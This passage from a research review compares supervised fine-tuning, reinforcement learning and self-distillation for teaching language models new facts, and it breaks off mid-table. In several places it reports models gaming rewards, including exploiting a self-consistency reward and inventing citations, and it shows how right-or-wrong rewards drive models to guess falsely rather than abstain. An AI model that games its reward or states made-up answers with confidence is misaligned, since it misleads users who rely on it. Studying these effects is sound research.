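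When there are many possible answers, the alternative is to make far more attempts. In Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle, about 35 successful groups gave an even chance of learning a rare move, which is a rough guide to how many a fact would need. If an answer has a probability of one in a million, groups of five rollouts would need about 7 million groups to produce 35 successes. Yang and colleagues' larger runs used 80,000 groups for 10,000 questions, so reaching 35 successes for this one fact would take almost 90 such runs.

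The real number could be much lower, because practice on the same question makes later successes more likely. In the puzzle, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied how often each problem appeared while keeping the number of groups fixed. Six of ten runs learned the move when every problem appeared once, and all ten did when every problem appeared 32 or 64 times. Training on one fact is the extreme case of this repetition. But the first success would still take about a million attempts on average, and a developer who can recognise the right answer could simply give it to the model.

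### Does partial credit help?

A reward that gives partial credit for nearly correct answers can greatly shorten the search, as it did for Clay and colleagues' film quotations. For a numerical fact such as a year of birth, the reward could rise as the guess gets closer, so even wrong guesses would help steer the model toward the right year.

Names have no such scale, but a grader could still give credit for each letter in the right place. With an alphabet of 30 letters, a model that guessed systematically would need at most 180 tries to find the six letters of "Lübeck", compared with up to 729 million if the grader only marked the whole name right or wrong. (A real model writes tokens, which usually contain several letters.) Such a reward might well store the fact, but only because the grader reveals the answer a piece at a time.

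Most schemes for partial credit reward something else. *KnowRL* (2025) splits the model's reasoning into separate statements, checks each one against a knowledge base and bases the reward on the share that the knowledge base supports. This gives more detailed feedback than a single mark. But the method only checks statements the model has already written, so the update moves probability from poorly supported reasoning to better supported reasoning.

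In *Knowledge-to-Verification*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on fill-in-the-blank questions about agriculture, law and medicine. They gave 6 points for a correct answer and up to 1 more for sound reasoning, but only if the answer was correct. Without that condition, their 3-billion-parameter model collected reasoning points while its answers remained poor, and its score on an agriculture test dropped from 62.8% to 53.4%. The condition prevents this, but it also means the reasoning points can't guide the model towards an answer it never gives.

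The same model scored 62.8% on the agriculture test after RL, compared with 41.4% after SFT on the same questions, and 78.5% compared with 54.1% on a medical test. These scores come from benchmarks separate from the training questions, so they don't show which version remembered more of its training facts. SFT on short answers had also apparently left the model worse at answering questions in general, since the SFT version scored only 14.8% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 65.2% for the RL version.

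Partial credit can also give the model nothing to learn from. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four methods on a path-finding task that the starting model never solved. Two of them estimated the value of each intermediate step by sampling ways to continue from it and counting the successes. None of the continuations succeeded, so every step was given a value of zero. All four methods finished with a success rate of zero, even though the researchers trained the two that valued intermediate steps about five times as long as the others.

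### Hints and search

A hint can make the right answer likely enough to appear in a rollout. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a hint to the prompt when every rollout in a group fails and leaves hints out at test time. For the Brandhorst question, the hint might be that she was born on the Trave. However, the update makes the answer more probable given both the question and the hint, so the method relies on the improvement carrying over to the question alone.

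That may work for a method of solving problems, but *SE-BENCH* suggests it may not work for arbitrary facts. When Yuan and colleagues left the manual in the prompt during the training updates, models trained with either RL or SFT scored zero on tests without it. The model could read the names in its prompt during training, so it could use them without storing them.

Search during rollouts has the same weakness, because a model that can look up Brandhorst's birthplace gets its reward without remembering it. To address this, *R1-Searcher++* (2025) adds a separate step in which another model rewrites correct search-based answers as reasoning without search, and the original model is trained on the rewrites with a memorization loss. RL teaches the model when and how to search, but the model learns the facts by imitating the rewritten answers.

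### Learning from a copy that has seen the answer

The best case for storing new facts from a model's own rollouts is self-distillation. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use two copies of a model in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. The student receives only the question and writes an answer. The teacher also receives material containing the correct answer, and at each token of the student's answer it gives probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

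One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's original training data ended. Under strict grading, the model answered 0% of questions correctly before this training, 80% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 89% after self-distillation. With the right article in its prompt, it scored 91%. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year, it scored 80% after SFT and 98% after self-distillation.

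Shenfeld and colleagues show that their method can be interpreted as RL. The reward for each token is the log of the teacher's probability for it minus the log of the student's. Under this interpretation, reward training has stored new facts using the student's own outputs. But the reward comes from a teacher that is given the answer, and it scores each token rather than marking the whole output right or wrong.

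The training objective also matters. Suppose the student gives Lübeck a probability of one in a billion and samples "Hamburg", while the teacher gives Lübeck 99%. A reward for the sampled token would only indicate that "Hamburg" was a bad choice. In the version that worked best for Shenfeld and colleagues, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for all tokens. The push on each token is the teacher's probability minus the student's, so Lübeck gets a push of 0.99 even though the student never sampled it. They prove the link with RL for a different objective, which weights each token by the student's probability and would make the push on Lübeck less than one ten-millionth.

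Even with a teacher, letting the student write the whole answer is wasteful. Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, measured how much the two copies disagreed at each point in an answer. In one example, about a company's marketing team, the teacher was likely to name the team's leaders, but the student began a generic description of what marketing teams do. After that, the teacher's predictions mostly matched the student's next words, because those words were reasonable ways to finish the sentence. On a set of chemistry questions, the disagreement was more than three times as large in the first quarter of an answer as in the last.

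In this method, the student writes by default, but the teacher chooses the next token wherever the two disagree strongly. On the disaster articles, the method matched ordinary self-distillation with 38% fewer training tokens. On a memo about a fictional company, it used 48% fewer tokens but scored 1.35 points lower. The savings should be smaller for one-word answers such as "Hamburg", which are too short for the student to diverge from the teacher partway through.

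## How does supervised fine-tuning on facts compare?

Models stored many new facts only when people supplied the answers, and the simplest way to train on supplied answers is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT stores new facts, but it can also damage facts the model already held. Its effect depends on how well the model knew the answers before training.

### Four degrees of knowledge

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this with PaLM 2, a Google model. Before training it, they asked it each question with ten different prompts and collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt. The 170 answers placed each question in one of four classes:

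- HighlyKnown (24% of the questions): every greedy answer was correct
- MaybeKnown (23%): some greedy answers were correct
- WeaklyKnown (17%): no greedy answer was correct, but at least one sampled answer was
- Unknown (36%): none of the 170 answers was correct

The Brandhorst question would be WeaklyKnown, because the greedy answer is Hamburg but Lübeck appears among the samples. An answer in the Unknown class could still have a probability of up to about 2%. However, after fine-tuning, the models never got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right, so most of those facts were probably missing.

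The researchers then trained separate models, each on questions from a single class, using training sets of equal size. The table shows the models' accuracy on other questions from all four classes. The best stopping point is where accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the training data.

| Training questions | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes |
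|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Training on MaybeKnown facts, which the model only half knows, worked best. It raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown facts, and barely lowered accuracy on the easy questions. So SFT can improve recall as well as store answers. Long training on Unknown facts did the most damage, lowering accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8%.

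### New facts come slowly and at a cost

In a second experiment, Gekhman and colleagues mixed known and unknown questions in different proportions. The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly. At the best stopping point it had learned most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown questions from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its test accuracy was lower the more unknown questions the set contained. A simple formula fits the results well:

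test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Here K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half the set is unknown, the model should score about 40.6% after learning only the known half and about 36.4% after learning everything. The same pattern held, more weakly, for seven kinds of question that never appeared in training, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

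In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the best questions for RL training were those the model never answered correctly in 128 samples, whereas the Unknown questions were the worst for SFT. This is probably because SFT makes the model imitate answers it doesn't know, while RL strengthens only answers the model has produced.

This may partly explain why SFT did so much worse than RL in Yang and colleagues' comparison, since their SFT data included answers the models didn't know. Leaving those answers out makes SFT close to rejection fine-tuning, which did about as well as GRPO in Zhang and colleagues' PopQA experiment when the answers were fresh. But it can't be the whole explanation, because unknown answers did little harm early in training, yet Yang and colleagues' SFT models barely improved at any point.

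### Why does learning one fact damage another?

One explanation is that the model learns to guess. When a model can't answer a training question, it can still reduce its errors by learning what kind of answer such questions usually have. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the model then gives this kind of answer to any unfamiliar question.

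In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice exam questions where the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C, while the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over all four letters. As the test questions became less familiar, the probabilities the model gave to B and C each moved towards one half. In another experiment, they replaced the training answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", and the model learned to say this mainly when it didn't know the answer. When they instead spread the same number of "I don't know" answers over the training questions at random, the model gave that answer equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. RL also left the model with a default answer for unfamiliar questions, which depended on what earned the highest average reward.

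This explains how a model behaves when it doesn't know an answer, but it doesn't explain as well why the model loses answers it used to give reliably. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of those losses. It first reproduces the 2024 result in newer open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The smallest model learned 95% of 8,000 unknown facts, while its accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. When trained only on known facts, it scored 96%.

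The model was then trained on the countries of invented places. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Training on a million name-like places reduced its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on a million codes reduced it by at most 4. If the damage came from a habit of guessing or a lack of storage space, the codes should have done about as much harm.

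Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference by treating the model as a memory that links a key, the hidden state for a place, to an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also changes the score of "Greece" for Milan:

change for Milan = push towards Greece × overlap between the keys of Bergadena and Milan

After enough such changes, "Greece" becomes a more likely answer for Milan than "Italy". A random code has little overlap, so the answer for Milan is less likely to change. In a test with 10,000 places, the loss shrank from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and 2.1 as the names were made less name-like.

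Both explanations may be partly right. Overlapping place names don't obviously explain why Gekhman and colleagues saw damage to question types that never appeared in training. That damage may occur partly because learning new facts makes the learned answers more probable even in unrelated contexts, an earlier finding described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025).

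It is also unclear whether the model loses the old fact or only the ability to recall it. Kaplan and colleagues think some of the errors may be failures of recall. Calderon and Yona's test could settle this by checking whether the fine-tuned model can still complete the original Wikipedia passage about Milan. If it can, RL might restore the lost answer without reteaching the fact.

### Does a fact learned from one question carry over to another?

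SFT trains the model on specific wording. Even if the training set contains only the question "Where was Ottilie Brandhorst born?", the model may answer "Hamburg" when asked which town the botanist came from.

Overlapping keys may explain why. Suppose a question's key has two equally strong parts, one from the person and one from the wording. Training on a single wording strengthens the links from both parts to "Lübeck" equally, so a new wording gets only half the support, which may not be enough to outweigh the support for "Hamburg". With n wordings, every example strengthens the link from the person, but the link from each wording is strengthened only by examples that use it. If training stops when the trained wordings reach the same level of support as before, a new wording gets n/(n + 1) of that support, or 91% with ten wordings. Real hidden states don't divide into such separate parts,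 but the example shows how varied wording can help even when the fact stays the same. This explanation also fits Calderon and Yona's finding that rewording a question made no difference for facts from Wikipedia, which probably appear in many forms in models' training data.

Few studies directly test whether models can answer reworded questions about facts learned through SFT. *MixSD* (2026) cites earlier studies reporting that SFT often needs repeated variations of a fact, or broad coverage of the material, to store it reliably. In the experiment on 2025 natural disasters, Shenfeld and colleagues first trained the model to predict the text of the articles, and it answered 9% of the direct questions and 7% of the indirect ones correctly. After SFT on questions and answers instead, it answered 80% of each correctly. The question set was about five times as long as the articles, so it offered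 more variety as well as a more suitable format.

Models learn more from documents when they practise on them in several ways. In *Inject, Align, Recover*, Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026) had models continue a document from its opening, rebuild it from a summary or outline, or reproduce it after a short instruction. They then trained the models on questions and, finally, combined the models' weights with the original ones to restore general abilities. On one collection, Qwen3-4B trained this way answered 50.5% of 750 new questions at least partly correctly, compared with 42.4% after SFT on questions alone.

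More training explains about half of that gain, because SFT on questions reached about 46.8% with as many training tokens. The remaining difference is only about 28 questions. Some of the new questions may also concern facts that no training question mentioned, in which case the result reflects both how much of the documents the training covered and how flexibly the model could use what it learned.

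The questions may not need to cover every fact if the model also trains on the documents. *DKL* (Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues, 2026) combined next-token training on documents with a set of questions and answers half as long as the documents. An earlier method that relied on questions alone used four times as much question-and-answer text. When a search tool had failed to find the right passage, accuracy rose from 54% to 79%. That improvement is large, even though the high starting score suggests that models could often answer from general knowledge or the wrong passages.

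### What does RL add once the facts are in place?

In *RING*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of RL on facts that a model had only recently stored. They added separate memory weights to Qwen3-8B and trained them to predict 170,000 news documents from after the model's original training data ended. They then used SFT to teach the model to write out a relevant passage from memory before answering, and RL to reward correct answers, the right format and passages that matched the originals. The weights that store the news stayed fixed during both of these later stages.

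The original model answered 6.8% of the English test questions correctly. This rose to 28.4% after SFT and 35.1% after RL. The documents behind the test questions didn't appear in the SFT or RL data, so RL can't have taught the model those answers directly. It must have made the model better at using what it had stored in earlier training. Without the reward for accurate passages, the score was 32.2%, so the rewards for format and correct answers alone produced a little over half of RL's gain over SFT.

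The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that SFT before RL helps mainly when the starting model is weak and can do harm when the model is already strong. That evidence concerns reasoning, not factual recall.

### Does SFT memorize while RL generalizes?

In an influential 2025 paper, "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained models on navigation tasks and on a card game in which the player combines four card values to make 24. They then tested the models under changed conditions. In the card game, for example, picture cards that had counted as 10 in training counted as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. According to the same survey, scores on the changed tasks kept falling as SFT continued.

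The paper didn't test factual recall. In its card game, a player can work out a solution from the cards and the rules, so a model that has only memorized old solutions hasn't learned what the task is meant to teach. But a model can't work out Brandhorst's birthplace, so it has to memorize it. For facts, generalizing can mean giving a learned answer when the question is worded differently, using it in an inference, or getting better at recalling other facts. A method can do well at one of these and badly at another.

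Later studies also dispute that the slogan holds for reasoning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues' SFT data contained no long written reasoning and that some later comparisons stopped training early. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that ordinary SFT could match or beat RL given suitable data.

An RL run also generates far more answers than SFT usually trains on. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, corrected for this with Qwen models. SFT generalised much better when it had as many correct answers as RL, and it matched RL when the total number of sampled answers was equal. SFT on a careful mixture of data sources did better than RL. The same imbalance affects the comparison on facts, where Yang and colleagues' larger RL runs made 400,000 attempts while SFT had one set of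 reference answers to 10,000 questions.

### Which method forgets less?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with SFT or RL (GRPO), so that they could compare versions with equal scores on the new task. The tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. RL left scores on six unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

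The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. This explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition network. For the small network, the researchers could calculate which correct labels lay closest to its original outputs, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. RL's usual advantage therefore seems to come from training on the model's own answers, which leads the model to a correct solution near its starting point.

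That advantage should be smaller for facts. A mathematics problem has many correct solutions, some of them close to what the model would have written without training. The Brandhorst question has only one correct answer, give or take the wording, so RL has few alternatives to reinforce. None of the tasks in *RL's Razor* taught facts known to be new. In *SE-BENCH*, RL stored nothing, so it can't be compared with SFT at an equal score. For facts that a model already holds, the best evidence on RL is Yue and Vance's count, in which 1.1–1.5% of answers changed from right to wrong.

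A theoretical paper on reasoning tasks, *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), concludes that SFT removes old solutions that conflict with the new task but keeps the others. Facts seem less well protected. Learning many facts like "Bergadena is in Greece" made the model forget facts like "Milan is in Italy", even though the two don't conflict.

SFT can avoid most of this loss. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on known facts for one pass, saved a frozen copy, and then penalized the model whenever its output probabilities drifted from the copy's. The model learned nearly as many new facts as without the penalty, within 1.5 points, and its accuracy on old facts fell by 2 points instead of 15. Penalizing changes to the weights worked much less well. The output penalty is a form of self-distillation and needs neither a reward nor the model's own rollouts.

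### Learning from a copy that can see the answer

On-policy self-distillation stored facts about 2025 disasters better than supervised fine-tuning did. Its teacher is a copy of the model that has the source or answer in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting only when they taught the model skills, not after training on the disaster articles.

*MixSD* measured both learning and forgetting with facts about a small invented world. It also introduced a method that writes each training answer one token at a time. In the version shown here, each token is equally likely to come from a copy of the model that has seen the correct answer or from one that hasn't. The second column shows recall on the training questions themselves. The last column averages MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, with three mathematics benchmarks and one for programming.

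| Model and training | New facts recalled | MMLU | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 0% | 77.6% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 100% | 68.1% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, on-policy self-distillation | 100% | 53.7% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MixSD | 89% | 59.9% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0% | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 100% | 67.4% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, on-policy self-distillation | 99% | 53.6% | 61.8% |
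| Qwen3-8B, MixSD | 97% | 71.5% | 72.4% |

On-policy self-distillation had a higher average score than SFT but did clearly worse on MMLU, the benchmark that depends most on knowledge. SFT's average was low mainly because of mathematics. It cut the 4-billion-parameter model's score on school math problems from 92.6% to 23.4%, while the model's programming score hardly changed.

The model may have stopped writing out its reasoning after training on bare answers. Shenfeld and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a reasoning model on medical answers without explanations. Its responses became 29% shorter and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. So some of what looks like forgetting on these benchmarks is probably the model reasoning less rather than losing facts.

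Self-distillation also needs a model that can use the material in its prompt well. On chemistry questions, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better with 7 billion parameters and 7 points better with 14 billion. It took about two and a half times as much computation as SFT. In *MixSD*'s tests, a 1.7-billion-parameter model kept even less of its general ability after self-distillation than after SFT.

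Whether such a method can store facts depends on its objective. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) used a teacher that had learned the facts through SFT and didn't need them in its prompt. The teacher correctly answered 84.6% of 809 questions about recent facts. The student's score fell from 11.3% before distillation to 9.6% afterwards.

They used reverse KL, which weights each token by the student's own probability and so barely changes the probability of an answer the student almost never gives. Forward KL weights by the teacher's probabilities instead. On invented lookup tables, switching from reverse to forward KL raised recall of new entries from 11% to 54% in Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% in Gemma-2-2B. Whether the student or the teacher had written the text made almost no difference to recall.

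The paper's title is too broad, because distillation on the student's own outputs did teach new facts under forward KL. This finding also resolves the apparent conflict with the disaster experiment, since Shenfeld and colleagues got their best results with forward KL.

### The four approaches side by side

Most of these results come from open models with at most 14 billion parameters. "No evidence" means none of the studies discussed so far tested the question. The last row covers on-policy self-distillation where the teacher's prompt includes the source or answer.

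| Training | Storing new facts | Improving recall of facts already held | Generalising to other wordings | Preserving old knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Yes: 80% on 2025 disasters (Shenfeld and colleagues) | Some, best with half-known facts (Gekhman and colleagues) | No direct test; practising on documents in varied ways probably helps (Kou and colleagues) | Poor: a loss of 15 points, or 2 with a penalty on drift (Kaplan and colleagues) |
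| RL with a right-or-wrong reward | None in *SE-BENCH*; no test with ordinary facts | Yes: 13–16 points on Natural Questions (Yang and colleagues) | No evidence for newly stored facts | Good on general benchmarks (*RL's Razor*); few factual answers lost (Yue and Vance) |
| SFT followed by RL | Yes, mainly through SFT (*SE-BENCH*) | Yes, for recently stored news (Xu and colleagues) | No direct test | No evidence |
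| On-policy self-distillation | Yes: 89% on 2025 disasters (Shenfeld and colleagues) | No evidence | No direct test of rewording; 98% on indirect questions (Shenfeld and colleagues) | Mixed: better than SFT on average in larger models, worse on MMLU (*MixSD*) |

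## Can reward training make factual errors worse?

Most of the comparisons so far count correct answers, so they don't distinguish a false answer from "I don't know". That difference matters to anyone relying on the model. If training turns ten "I don't know" responses into four correct answers and six false ones, accuracy rises, but so does the number of errors. A right-or-wrong reward encourages this change because a false answer and "I don't know" both score 0.

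### When does guessing pay?

Suppose a model's best guess about Ottilie Brandhorst's birthplace has a 5% chance of being right. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing scores 0.05 on average, which is more than the 0 for "I don't know". If errors instead carry a penalty of L, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above L/(1 + L). The model should then answer only when its chance of being right is above 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9.

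RL can produce this behaviour without the model calculating anything. Under a right-or-wrong reward, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. If it has probability q, the average push on it is −pq, where p is now the probability of the correct answer. On a question the model never gets right, p is close to zero and the push almost vanishes. Guessing on such questions therefore has to spread from questions the model sometimes gets right.

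The best-known version of the incentive argument is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which traces false answers to two stages of development. The first is pretraining, where the model can't infer an arbitrary fact such as a birthday from other facts. The paper proves, for an idealised setting, that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give no credit for that, so developers who choose models by accuracy favour those that guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature* by the same researchers, reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave even slight credit for expressing uncertainty.

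That argument is mainly about how developers select models. A right-or-wrong reward in RL is a more direct incentive, since it changes the weights.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a language model can only generate text, so incentives affect the style of its output but not whether it makes things up. This is correct about missing facts, because no scoring rule can supply them. But a model can also generate "I don't know", and a reward can make that answer far more common.

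### What happens to "I don't know" during RL?

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They tested the models on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which also requires combining facts. A binary reward gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". GRPO only compares rollouts within a group, so these values have the same effect as 1 and 0. A three-way reward gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a false answer.

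The table shows closed-book results, averaged over the four question sets.

| Model and reward | Correct | False | Abstained | Correct, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before RL | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Llama, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Llama, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| Qwen, before RL | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
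| Qwen, right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
| Qwen, three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |

The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention. Llama's correct answers rose by 4.6 percentage points and its false answers by 10.2. Its recall may not have improved, because it could have made the same gain in correct answers by guessing on the 14.8% of questions it used to decline and getting 31% of them right.

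Yang and colleagues measured gains of 13 to 16 points on Natural Questions. For lost abstention to explain all of that, their original models must have declined to answer at least that share of the questions, and more if any of the new guesses were wrong. In the *TruthRL* tests, Llama abstained on about 7% of Natural Questions before RL, so lost abstention could account for some of these gains, but probably not most of them.

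The three-way reward cut false answers by about 33 points for Llama and 49 for Qwen. Correct answers also fell slightly, so the models made fewer errors only because they declined to answer more often. They did become better at choosing when to answer, as the last column shows.

To compare the two rewards, suppose three of five rollouts in a group say "Hamburg", one gives the correct answer, "Lübeck", and one says "I don't know". Under the right-or-wrong reward, "Lübeck" gets an advantage of 2 and the other four get −0.5 each. Under the three-way reward, "Lübeck" gets 1.75, "I don't know" gets 0.5 and each "Hamburg" gets −0.75. The three-way reward makes abstention more likely whenever the false answers in a group outnumber the correct ones. It also lets the model learn from a group with no correct answer, provided at least one rollout abstains.

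Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the reward at 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a false one. They ran this test on CRAG with retrieved documents in the prompt, so accuracy is higher than in the closed-book tests.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
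| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

As expected, the models answered less often when the reward for abstaining rose from 0 to 0.5. Correct answers fell by 6.1 points and false ones by 3.6. In net terms, about 63% of the lost answers were correct, below the 75% needed to make answering worthwhile under that reward. Whether this trade is good for users depends on how much an error would harm them.

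In another variant, Wei and colleagues rewarded the model for saying "I don't know" on any question it had failed to answer correctly in all 256 samples taken before RL. Adding this to the three-way reward didn't help. They attribute this to the labels, which stay fixed as the model improves. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that models start earning rewards on questions they had previously always failed.

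### Fewer errors, but no more correct answers

*KnowRL* gives an even clearer case of errors falling because the model declines to answer. Ren, Qiao and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a false answer, plus smaller rewards for correct format and for true statements in the reasoning, which was checked against a knowledge base. Ignoring those smaller rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the model's chance of being correct is above 67%.

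They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The table gives its results on 300 questions from SimpleQA and 300 from a Chinese counterpart after training with different parts of the reward changed or removed.

| Reward | SimpleQA: correct | False | Refused | Chinese set: correct | False | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 1.7% | 78.0% | 20.3% | 6.0% | 68.3% | 25.7% |
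| Full reward | 1.7% | 57.7% | 40.7% | 6.7% | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| No reward for true reasoning | 2.0% | 60.7% | 37.3% | 4.0% | 41.0% | 55.0% |
| No reward for answers or refusals | 2.0% | 80.7% | 17.3% | 7.3% | 75.3% | 17.3% |
| Refusals cost as much as errors | 1.0% | 78.7% | 20.3% | 7.0% | 84.3% | 8.7% |

On SimpleQA, the model answered five of the 300 questions correctly both before and after RL, so the entire fall in errors came from refusals. Rewarding refusals seems to have mattered much more than checking the reasoning, since errors fell without the checks and rose slightly when the checks were the only reward besides the one for format.

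The reward in the last row is closest to an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Errors rose by 16 points on the Chinese set but hardly changed on SimpleQA. In a related run that penalized refusals, the model at first refused more often, then increasingly guessed. A short run could therefore end before the guessing increases.

Even with the full reward, the model answered far too often. It attempted 59% of the SimpleQA questions, and about 97% of those attempts were wrong. A model that applied the 67% threshold accurately would have refused nearly all of those questions.

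Kale and Dhami used the name *KnowRL* for a separate method, also from 2025. A model invents tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible, then judges each one eight times. The reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority. On a test of whether models judged their own tasks consistently, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 33.6% to 43.0% and Qwen2.5-7B from 39.2% to 48.3%. Both also improved at recognising unanswerable questions in an outside dataset.

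These scores measure what the method is meant to improve, but they don't include closed-book accuracy or error rates. The method also rewards agreement, so eight identical wrong judgements earn the full reward. Kale and Dhami found that the models exploited the reward with tasks that were too simple or needlessly complex, which the researchers had to filter out.

### Do reasoning models make more factual errors?

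In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) argue that RL for reasoning makes models state more falsehoods. They compared six ordinary chat models with related reasoning models. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, 53.0% of DeepSeek-V3's answers were truthful, compared with 45.2% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On HalluQA, a Chinese test, the figures were 59.1% and 51.1%.

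However, four of the six reasoning models Li and Ng tested learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning and had no RL training themselves. These four include the models with the worst scores, so their errors are weak evidence about the effects of RL. Li and Ng's results for OpenAI's models also weigh against the idea that RL makes factual errors worse, since o1 was more truthful than GPT-4o on all three tests.

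The third test, HaluEval, raises a further doubt. The model has to choose which of two answers is correct, so random guessing should score about 50%. One of the imitation-trained models scored 12%. A score that far below chance suggests the model often failed to give a usable choice, which is a different problem from getting facts wrong. Li and Ng don't report how often the models abstained either.

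Part of their theoretical explanation is that a model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong. This explains why existing errors survive RL, but not why RL would create new ones. They also argue that RL needs varied outputs to find rare correct answers, and that this variety increases the risk of false statements. That could add errors, but their comparison of finished models doesn't test whether it does.

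*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reaches a more mixed conclusion. Models trained with SFT and then RL generally made fewer factual errors, while those trained by imitation alone, or by RL without SFT first, made more. Developers have also reported conflicting results. DeepSeek-R1 improved on SimpleQA, but OpenAI's o3 made more false statements.

A better way to isolate the effect of RL is to follow the same model through its training. Naboulsi (2026) did this for invented citations in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, testing 12 open models from successive stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. For questions about real but obscure works, the estimated chance that a response contained an invented citation rose from 4.8% in the original models to 56.7% after the final stage.

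Most of that increase had happened by the end of SFT. Compared with the original models, the odds of an invented citation were about 10 times as high after SFT and 17 times as high after DPO. They were still 17 times as high after the final stage, which included RL, so this stage made no measurable difference. A simple explanation for much of the rise is that the models learned to follow instructions. When Naboulsi asked for citations, the trained models invented them in 74% of responses, compared with 34% without the request.

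### What do the figures for leading models show?

Accuracy alone can hide a large difference in how often models give false answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) cites an example from the GPT-5 system card, the document that describes the model's tests and risks. On SimpleQA questions, the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% falsely, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% falsely, and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but gave almost three times as many false answers.

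Kalai and colleagues tested four larger models from 2025 on the same questions. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares its two answers, and abstains if they disagree. The percentages below follow from their scores with and without a penalty for errors, and rounding could shift them by about a percentage point.

| Model | Correct | False | Abstained | With safeguard: correct | False | Abstained |
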